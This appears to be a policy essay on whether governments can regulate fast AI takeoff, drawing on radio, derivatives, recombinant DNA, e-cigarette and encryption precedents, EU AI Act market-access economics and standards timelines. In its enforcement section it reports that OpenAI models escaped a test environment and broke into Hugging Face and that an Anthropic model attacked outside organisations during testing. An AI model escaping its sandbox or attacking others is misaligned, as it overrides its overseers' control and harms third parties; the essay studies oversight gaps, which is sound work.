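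Zenith Radio Corporation's licence let its station near Chicago broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only if a station in Denver did not want the time. Zenith broadcast at other times and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. Wilkerson (1926), in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, found for Zenith on 16 April, holding that Congress had written its regulations into the Radio Act of 1912 and had denied the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, the power to add more. The Federal Judicial Center notes that an appeals court had already ruled in 1923 that the Secretary had to license anyone who met the statutory requirements. On 9 July 1926 Hoover gave up and asked the stations to regulate themselves.

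Almost 200 new radio stations opened before Congress passed a new Radio Act on 23 February 1927, and existing stations changed frequencies and raised their power as they liked. The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." The Act created a regulator, the Federal Radio Commission (1927), which reported that it had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths. When the law took effect, 129 stations were broadcasting outside the authorised scale of frequencies, and each interfered with three wavelengths. Forty-one stations, some of which may have been among the 129, were using or overlapping channels assigned to Canada.

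The commission first met on 15 March. It cleared the Canadian channels and issued temporary permits from 24 April, expecting all 129 stations to be back on authorised frequencies within about ten days. New licences took effect on 15 June, 14 months after the Zenith ruling.

The stations needed a clear frequency more than ever, but the Secretary could no longer withhold one. A new statute could therefore repair the damage, even though Congress acted late. The spectrum was still scarce, the transmitters were in the United States, where inspectors could find them, and interference stops when a station changes frequency.

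The delay still did lasting harm. Less than eight months without control had made the excess of stations considerably harder to reduce. The new law gave the commission no means of buying out stations, so it found room for all 732, although one commissioner said people in every part of the country wanted fewer.

The two radio laws support Dickinson's preference for broad standards. The 1912 Act set out detailed rules and gave the Secretary no power to adapt them. The 1927 Act told the commission to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and in 1943 the Supreme Court held that the same standard, by then in a newer statute, covered contracts between stations and national networks. But Congress put the standard in a statute written for one technology and created a new agency to apply it, and Dickinson generally advises against both.

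### Over-the-counter derivatives, 1998–2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. In an interest rate swap, for example, a company with a floating-rate loan pays a bank a fixed sum each year and receives payments that rise and fall with interest rates, which protects the company if rates go up. In 1974 Congress gave a new agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), authority over nearly all derivatives and required traders to use exchanges the agency supervised.

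In the 1980s banks and securities firms began to sell swaps privately, or "over the counter". *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003), a report for Congress, explains that the CFTC did not try to oversee this market. The dealers were not the futures brokers it normally supervised, and banking regulators were content to leave them alone. The CFTC formally exempted swaps in 1989 and revised the exemption in 1993. To stay exempt, swaps had to meet four conditions, including that the parties negotiate each contract individually and not trade on anything like an exchange. By 2000 the market met only the condition that limited trading to institutions and wealthy individuals.

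On 7 May 1998 the CFTC asked the public whether the exemptions still made sense. Its release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, put the face value of the main types of contract at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, up 154 per cent from the end of 1994. Face value greatly exaggerates the money at stake, and the CFTC estimated the contracts' market value at about 3 per cent of it, or $860 billion. The CFTC did not propose a rule, and it promised that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

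Other officials were nonetheless alarmed. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes notes from a meeting that April recording a worry that the market "could flee to London". According to the case study *Lessons Learned?*, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission responded within hours of the release. By July the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, was fighting to keep the agency's existing powers. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), she warned that a bill before Congress would prevent the CFTC from acting on parts of the market even in an emergency.

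That autumn, losses on borrowed money and derivatives nearly destroyed a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, and the Federal Reserve organised a rescue by its creditors. Although this might have strengthened Born's case, in November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the main financial regulators, recommended that Congress exclude most of these contracts from the CFTC's governing law. Its report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), put the market's face value at $80 trillion, on a broader measure than the CFTC's. Congress largely followed the recommendation in December 2000.

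The financial system failed in 2008. The CFTC's chairman later testified that derivatives had "played a central role", though there were many causes.

Slow procedure cannot explain this failure, because the crisis came ten years after the release, and Congress had replaced the radio law in only ten months. The regulators also had a clear warning in 1998.

Swap dealers still needed American law, despite fears that their business would move to London. As Jickling describes, they worried that a court might treat swaps as illegal futures contracts and refuse to enforce them. The government could have offered legal certainty in return for, say, reporting and capital requirements. Instead, Congress settled the question in the dealers' favour and gave up most of that leverage. It brought most swaps under regulation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so the industry had not moved beyond the law's reach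 in 1998, though officials had acted as if it might.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Oversight of recombinant DNA began before most laboratories used the technique. In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that they could splice DNA from one organism into a bacterium, which then copied it. Other biologists worried that someone might put genes from a cancer virus into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and they asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so that October.

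In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The NIH issued binding guidelines for the research it funded on 23 June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter.

The NIH took more than twice as long as Congress had taken over radio, but it was not late, because scientists had stopped the riskiest work while it deliberated. In effect, they did voluntarily what *Regulation of Emerging Risks* recommends that agencies require. It helped that few laboratories could yet do the experiments and that little money was at stake. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, did not receive American approval until 1982.

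Most American researchers in the field also depended on NIH grants, so the agency could withhold their funding. Its hold on private companies was much weaker because the guidelines did not bind them, and bills to extend the guidelines to industry failed in Congress. Companies mostly complied voluntarily. If a handful of rich companies had led the field in 1974, as they lead AI now, the NIH would have had far less influence over the riskiest work.

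The feared epidemics never happened, but that doesn't prove the guidelines prevented them. The NIH did manage to put rules in place before it knew whether they were necessary. Acting without that knowledge is the central difficulty in Collingridge's dilemma, and the NIH handled it by starting with strict rules and beginning to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than biologists had thought. Genus and Stirling list "keeping options open" among Collingridge's own remedies, and rules that an agency can easily relax are one way to do that.

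### How much can three cases prove?

Radio and derivatives appear here because their regulators lost control. Cases chosen this way can show how such failures happen, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the cases where regulators kept control as a technology leapt ahead.

Other collections of cases have the same weakness. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) covers a much longer span, from the Model T to Airbnb, but it too studies innovations that disrupted existing policy. Dickinson argues that lawmakers usually overreact, using the printing press, magazines and elevators as examples. In those cases the alarm now looks foolish, so they are no more representative, and they support the opposite conclusion.

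A fairer sample would include every technology that grew faster than some fixed rate, whatever happened to its regulator. Researchers can also compare cases that began alike. Cortez's pair is useful because both agencies began with threats and only one followed up with binding rules. But medical software and the internet differ in many other ways, and two agencies are a very small sample. Recombinant DNA is a weaker comparison for radio and derivatives, because it differed from them in how many people were involved, how much money was at stake and how willing the regulated were to wait.

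The cases are more relevant to a slow takeoff than to a fast one. Radio grew from its first broadcasting stations to almost 600 in about four years, and the face value of the main swaps doubled roughly every 22 months in the mid-1990s. None of these technologies did the research that produced its successor. People drove the growth, and legislators could keep up with it if they wanted to.

These industries also never stopped needing what the state controlled. Radio stations still needed clear frequencies, swap dealers still needed courts, and biologists still needed grants. A court took away the radio regulator's power, and Congress took away the derivatives regulator's. These precedents therefore don't support the possibility that AI could make a developer rich or self-sufficient enough to ignore a government. Support for that would have to come from evidence about what AI developers need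 and how soon they could do without it.

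## When do market access rules work?

A developer will usually accept a government's conditions of sale if access to the market is worth more than the cost of complying. If maintaining separate versions of the product would be expensive, the developer may follow the same rules everywhere, including in countries that never adopted them.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, because many of the rules that spread this way come from the European Union. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR rights to have their data erased and to move it elsewhere, neither of which US federal law required.

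### How European rules spread

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They divide a company's response into two decisions: whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. Five conditions make both more likely:

- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies dominate it.
- European rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects, since otherwise companies would have nothing to change abroad.
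- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Buyers and sellers do not react strongly if the rules raise costs or reduce quality.
- Two versions of the product cost more than one.

By one estimate, the EU has at least 15 per cent of the world market for AI, while other methods give figures of 20 and 22 per cent.

The second decision is a comparison of profits outside Europe. A company sells the compliant version there if

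R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where R₁ and R₂ are revenue from the compliant and non-compliant versions, V₁ and V₂ are the running costs of compliance for each, F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and D is the cost of duplicated development. The fixed cost of meeting the European rules does not appear, because the company has already paid it in order to stay in Europe.

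Suppose a developer could earn €40 billion outside Europe with a non-compliant model, or €39 billion with a compliant one, which customers like slightly less. The non-compliant model costs €0.1 billion to run and the compliant one €0.3 billion. Choosing the non-compliant model also adds F, which is €0.1 billion, and the cost of duplication. If duplication costs €1.5 billion, the developer would net €38.3 billion with the non-compliant model and €38.7 billion with the compliant one, so it sells the compliant model everywhere. If duplication costs only €0.5 billion, the non-compliant model would net €39.3 billion, so the developer makes two versions.

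Making a separate version for one market is expensive when a rule affects an early stage of development. A developer can show a chatbot's disclosure notice only to Europeans, but to confine a rule about training to Europe, it would have to train a second model. Rules about training are therefore the most likely to spread worldwide, but also the most likely to slow a developer down.

So far, the large developers have mostly chosen to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Lawfare). *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI publishing summaries of its training data and Anthropic preparing a tool to detect watermarks in its models' text. These measures take little time, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a rule threatened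 its lead.

### When a lead is worth more than the sales

Suppose the same developer makes a profit of €6 billion a year in Europe and trains one major model a year. A new European rule requires safety tests partway through training. The tests cost €0.2 billion and delay the model by three months everywhere, because there is only one training run.

If each month of delay costs the developer €0.5 billion, compliance costs €1.7 billion a year, less than the €6 billion it would lose by leaving Europe. If each month costs €3 billion, compliance costs €9.2 billion and the developer does better by leaving. Leaving becomes the better choice when a month of delay costs more than about €1.9 billion.

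Fast-growing sales could push the cost of delay that high even without a takeoff. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew almost fivefold between the end of 2025 and the following spring, from $9 billion to over $44 billion. If that took four months, following the same path a month later would have lowered annualised revenue by roughly $9 billion, or a fifth. A company with a fifth of its customers in Europe would lose about the same amount by leaving. Growth has since slowed (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026), so by the same reasoning it would now take a delay of closer to two months to lose as much as leaving would.

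Takeoff would give developers another reason to hurry, because a developer that gets AI systems that are better at research a month before its rivals can use them to extend its lead. Suppose two developers follow the path in Gan's model of takeoff, one three months behind the other. To give a sense of the scale, the table shows how much of the total gain in capability the later developer still lacks when the first one finishes.

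| Length of takeoff | Gain the slower developer still lacks |
|---|---|
| 60 months | 23% |
| 18 months | 51% |
| 4 months | 93% |

The same three-month delay is a setback in the longest takeoff and close to total defeat in the shortest. These figures again assume that every takeoff has the same shape, and they do not measure the value of the lead. A developer that finished first might gain little if its rival caught up three months later. But a developer that feared permanent defeat would not accept a three-month delay to keep a fifth of its sales.

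### Models that developers never sell

A developer can also avoid a rule on sales without leaving Europe by selling an older model that complies and using its newest model only to build the next one. This gap would matter most in a software explosion, when a model might be worth more for research than as a product. Serving customers would also take up chips that the developer could use for research.

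The AI Act is largely a law about products. It defines "placing on the market" as first making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market (European Union, 2024). A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks, and a system is the usable tool built around a model. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU, but it mentions only systems, not general-purpose models.

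Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, contains three statements that are hard to reconcile. The duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market. All three statements arguably apply to a powerful model used only to build its successor.

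Some lawyers read the Act narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry as saying it "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes but doesn't endorse a related argument that using a general-purpose model internally may not trigger any duty, because the Act refers to putting systems into service but, for general-purpose models, refers only to placing them on the market.

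Apollo's memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), favours a broader reading of the Act. It argues that the exemption for development covers only activity before any deployment, such as experiments and training. On this view, once staff use a system for real work, the company has deployed it, and the Act applies unless the system is used solely for scientific research. The memorandum also argues, more tentatively, that giving EU staff access to a system could count as placing it on the market, because most internal uses are part of a business.

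The European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, also reads them broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run to retirement. The Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines on these duties will guide enforcement but are not binding. The courts could therefore disagree with the Commission's reading.

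Suppose a Californian company uses an unreleased model to choose experiments and write code for a successor that it plans to sell in Europe. The Act applies on the broad reading, under which this work is essential to a product, but not on the narrow reading, under which it is research before release. The broad reading is more plausible if the company already sells other products that depend on the model. If the company keeps the model in California and sells nothing built with it until takeoff is over, European regulators have little basis for applying the Act, even on the broad reading.

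### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market.

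The AI Office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent requests to more than 30 companies and asked the providers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

Its first contested cases are moving more slowly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had attacked three outside organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October and may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

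Opening a case will therefore have taken five or six months from OpenAI's disclosure. This is partly because the office had no powers in July and had never handled such a case, so later cases may go faster. But if opening a case took this long during a fast takeoff, the takeoff would be over, or nearly over, before proceedings began.

Bot Mutiny reports that a Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This is narrower than the Commission's statement about the whole lifecycle. By the official's account, the office would not act against a model that stayed inside the company and had no visible accidents, even if it was doing most of the company's research.

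The office also depends on developers to report incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office, but the Commission says OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act may not require companies to report future incidents of this kind. Staff numbers limit outside checks. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

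The maximum fine for a developer with €50 billion in turnover is €1.5 billion. That gives the developer a strong reason to complete a risk assessment, but not to give up a month's lead worth €3 billion. Withdrawing a model may not help much either. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and is using a different one.

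### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to make its leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software. Epoch AI later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in its ability to exploit software flaws.

The European Commission wanted access too, but it could not yet compel Anthropic to provide it. A spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

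Rules that take effect on general release would not have covered Mythos Preview in those weeks, although rules that cover any supply to a customer might have. Anthropic gave up sales for safety reasons, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid European law. But a developer in a race could make the same choice for a different reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason it was.

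The restriction lasted two months. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months is a short time in a slow takeoff, but it would be half of a four-month one.

### Models that anyone can download

A government can order a company to stop selling access to a model that runs on the company's own computers. But users of an open-weight model have their own copies, which will keep working even if the developer withdraws the original or goes out of business.

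American companies have quickly adopted Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and expect that removing the models later would take years.

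Downloaded models are slow to remove because companies train them further on their own data, connect them to other software and build products around their particular strengths and faults. To replace a model, a company has to repeat much of that work. A government would also have to find the models, which companies can run on private servers under other names. The longer the government waits, the more businesses will oppose a ban, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests.

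The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would work because contractors need the government's business, even if the Chinese developer doesn't care whether they use its free model.

Open-weight models matter less in a fast takeoff. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, so a fast takeoff could finish before anyone released a comparable model for download. In a slow takeoff, open models would have years to catch up and spread, and a licence requirement for the leading companies would cover a shrinking share of capable AI.

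### American e-cigarettes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also faced products that were already in use before it could review them. In December 2010 an appeals court ruled that the agency could regulate ordinary e-cigarettes only as tobacco products, not as medicines. The FDA took until May 2016 to issue a rule that brought them under tobacco law. According to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who used e-cigarettes rose from 1.5 per cent in 2011 to 16 per cent in 2015.

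The 2016 rule required e-cigarette makers to get FDA authorisation before sale. Thousands of products were already in the shops, so the FDA let them stay while the makers prepared applications. It first gave them two years, then in 2017 moved the deadline to 2022. High-school use of e-cigarettes rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019. Health groups sued, and a federal judge ordered an earlier deadline, which was postponed to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic.

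By then companies had submitted applications for more than 6.5 million products, about 4.5 million of them from one company. The FDA rejected most of these in bulk within a year, but it did not authorise its first e-cigarette until October 2021. By June 2023 it had authorised 23, while the Associated Press, using retail sales data, counted more than 9,000 kinds on sale. Many were unauthorised flavoured disposables from China. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 products.

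E-cigarette makers needed American customers throughout, and from 2016 the FDA had the legal power to keep their products off the market. It lost control because it acted late and then allowed existing products to stay. Removing a product already on sale is harder than withholding approval from a new one, because the agency has to find the importers and shops and take them to court. Some of the harm was reversible, since high-school use had fallen to 7.8 per cent by 2024.

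The small number of frontier developers makes them easier to regulate than e-cigarette makers, because the AI Office will not receive millions of applications. Companies that adapt and resell open-weight models are more like importers of disposable e-cigarettes, because there are many of them and new ones can appear quickly. A permissive start would also be harder to correct with AI, because AI could advance much further during a four-year extension than e-cigarettes did.

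### Market access in slow, medium and fast takeoffs

Market access rules are strongest in a slow takeoff. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models five years and three months later. If takeoff lasts more than five years, governments might just have time to write such a law after it begins, and would certainly have time to amend an existing one, though the EU has already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Developers would also probably need customers to help their AI improve, as well as for revenue. If progress is slow because AI has to learn from real hospitals and building sites, a government that controls access to those places controls something takeoff needs.

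In a medium takeoff, only laws that already exist or are nearly finished are likely to matter. Their force depends on how long developers keep selling their best models to pay for research. Developers currently need that money. Fortune's report on Anthropic's third quarter puts the company's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company also made an operating loss. Anthropic would struggle to replace a fifth of its customers, and investors might object if it tried.

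In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Charles Mok thinks the Brussels effect has weakened because countries now compete over AI and want their own models, but argues that the size and potential of the European market matter as much in AI as they did in earlier digital services. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes increasing this influence by making access to European data and factories conditional on signing the code of practice.

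Barczentewicz stresses that European companies have few alternatives to the leading American models, which can bring productivity gains worth five to ten times their price. A ban would therefore hurt European businesses more than most, and developers may doubt that the EU would impose one. Their doubt would grow during takeoff, as each new model became harder to do without.

European demand still gives the EU influence over developers while they need revenue. The EU would have more influence if it made permission to sell existing products depend on how a company handles its unreleased models, for example by requiring outside evaluation before internal use. A developer could then no longer satisfy the regulator with an old model while racing ahead with a new one. The narrow reading of the AI Act may rule this out, in which case the EU would need to amend the law before takeoff begins.

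Even that condition would be weak in a fast takeoff. The developer in the example would earn only €2 billion in Europe over four months, less than the €3 billion that a single month's lead is worth. It could give up that revenue, or ignore the condition, since any proceedings would probably start after takeoff had ended.

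## Can technical standards keep up?

Legislators usually write AI law in general terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but leaves engineers to work out what that means for a hiring tool or a medical scanner. Technical standards supply that detail and give regulators something specific to check.

### How a standard gains force

Committees of experts, many of them employed by the companies concerned, draft a standard. National members of a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then comment and vote, and the body publishes the text, which is voluntary at that point.

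*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) explains why companies adopt some standards readily and ignore others. A standard that lets products work together needs little encouragement, because a railway with its own gauge can't run trains on anyone else's track. A safety standard costs the company money and mostly protects other people, so the company needs an outside reason to comply, such as a law that refers to the standard or a large customer that demands a certificate from its suppliers. Few AI standards have had such backing. The 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported low adoption, with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions.

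Insurers can also give companies a reason to meet technical standards. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and an insurer that trusts its tests can charge more to cover untested equipment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for insurers to use audits against AI standards in the same way, and for governments to write good private standards into their purchasing rules. Many of its authors work in insurance and would gain from a larger market, but they have a good reason to prefer tests to past claims, since AI changes too fast for old losses to predict new ones.

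A standard therefore constrains a developer only if the developer needs a customer, insurer or market that requires compliance.

### From request to legal effect

Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their joint committee drafts it, and national members comment and vote. The Commission then checks the published text against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed "harmonised standard" has a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission, this means the authorities must prove that the company has not complied.

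In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted that October. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote. The committee would leave any remaining comments for the next version.

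Only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the route so far. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI systems.

| Step for EN 18286 | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the Commission's request | October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public consultation | 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Revision and formal vote | 11 June 2026 | 20 weeks |
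| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | 1 month |
| Commission review and listing | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

The consultation dates come from Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the date of the vote from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The whole process took about 41 months, most of it spent on drafting, but even the finished draft took nearly a year to gain legal effect. Skipping the vote could have saved at most 20 weeks, and companies would have received a text with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

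The other standards are further behind. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the logging standard, which covers the records an AI system must keep of its own operation, reached public consultation more than 15 months late. It should be published in May 2027. If the Commission again takes three months to review it, companies will then have about three months before the main duties apply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the drafts on bias and data quality had not yet reached consultation.

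Part of the delay comes from letting many people take part. CEN and CENELEC say that no earlier European work on AI standards drew such wide participation from industry, universities and civil society. Yet outsiders still find the process hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) came out on 27 November, when CEN and CENELEC were already struggling to finish.

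### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A company may comply without a harmonised standard, but it then has to work out what the Act requires and persuade the authorities that it is right. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The law moved the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The deadline for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

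The law firm Cooley calls the missing standards the main reason for delaying the rules on stand-alone systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites late guidance, the slow creation of national authorities, and late "common specifications", which the Commission can write when standards bodies fail to deliver. The original date might therefore have slipped even if the standards had been on time, but their absence gave companies and governments a strong argument for postponing compulsory rules until the voluntary standards were ready.

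The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's high-risk duties are now due to apply in December 2027 and August 2028, 79 and 87 months after the proposal. The original date was 63 months after it. If a five-year takeoff had begun on the day of the proposal, it would have ended in April 2026, before any high-risk duty applied and almost six months before the first harmonised standard had legal effect.

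That comparison is a little harsh, because the EU was not responding to an emergency. It passed the postponement in just over eight months, though delaying a duty is easier than writing one. The delay also means that more systems will reach the market before the duties apply, and those systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. Because AI systems are updated frequently, this exemption should be less damaging than the American one for existing e-cigarettes.

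None of these standards covers general-purpose models as such, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any that would. If it made a request in December 2026 and the work again took 41 months, the first standard would take legal effect in about May 2030.

### Faster ways to write the details

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies instead on a Code of Practice. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. This took a little over nine months and missed the legal deadline in May. There were no national votes. Developers could choose whether to sign, and Meta refused.

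The code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. A developer can use it to show compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity. It is also less precise. Commitment 8 requires developers of the most capable models to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk, provide adequate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, is devoted to how to interpret that commitment and what to do first. This work of interpretation has taken up some of the time saved in drafting.

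Companies can move faster still with their own safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what safeguards they will add. The code requires its signatories to have such a framework, so regulators partly check a developer against its own framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that an ISO standard usually takes about three years and suggests that companies could agree sooner through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and formal bodies could then improve on the result. The paper calls for a shared list of early capabilities that warn of dangerous ones, but it acknowledges the objection that capabilities may emerge too fast for anyone to keep the list accurate.

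The larger problem is a lack of independence, since a developer that writes its own framework chooses the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it. METR has already doubted Anthropic's judgement on one such threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any change publicly. Developers would be more tempted to use such a clause during a takeoff, when a small lead could matter a great deal.

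*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a compromise in which governments license private bodies to write standards and audit developers. These bodies would compete and could use AI for much of the work, which might make them far quicker than a committee of national delegates. But if developers can choose their auditor, they may choose the most lenient one. The system's success would depend largely on how strictly governments reviewed the licences, and those reviews would also have to keep pace with AI development.

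Lawmakers can also specify a result and leave the method open. The same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if its system foreseeably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the regulation entered into force, without waiting for a harmonised standard. Such a requirement can also become stricter without an amendment, because under the preamble safeguards are judged partly by the state of the art. But a provider can't be sure in advance what is adequate, and a regulator may have to argue the point in court. The approach works best when an inspector can recognise the forbidden result, as with these images. A rule that a model must not deceive its developers would be much harder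 to enforce this way.

Advocates of faster standards often point to the internet. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that TCP/IP, the communication rules the internet runs on, outpaced OSI, a rival that formal standards bodies developed more slowly. It warns that if those bodies can't speed up, large companies' own practices will become the standard. But users wanted TCP/IP because it let their computers communicate. A strict safety test has no such appeal, and a quick informal process may produce a weaker test.

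Roberts and Ziosi would have formal bodies handle well-understood problems and newer organisations write detailed specifications for the latest systems. Their evidence comes mainly from one subject, bias in language models, but Europe's experience fits it. The first finished European standard, EN 18286, covers how companies manage their work, which changes less from one model to the next than testing methods do. Because it covers management rather than testing, a regulator can't learn much from it about whether a particular new model is safe.

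### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for sensitive but unclassified government data. Banks and other businesses also adopted it. DES scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 binary digits, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Anyone who can try them all can read the message. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. Critics also suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), which had advised on the design, wanted a key short enough to break.

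The government nevertheless reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours, after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys.

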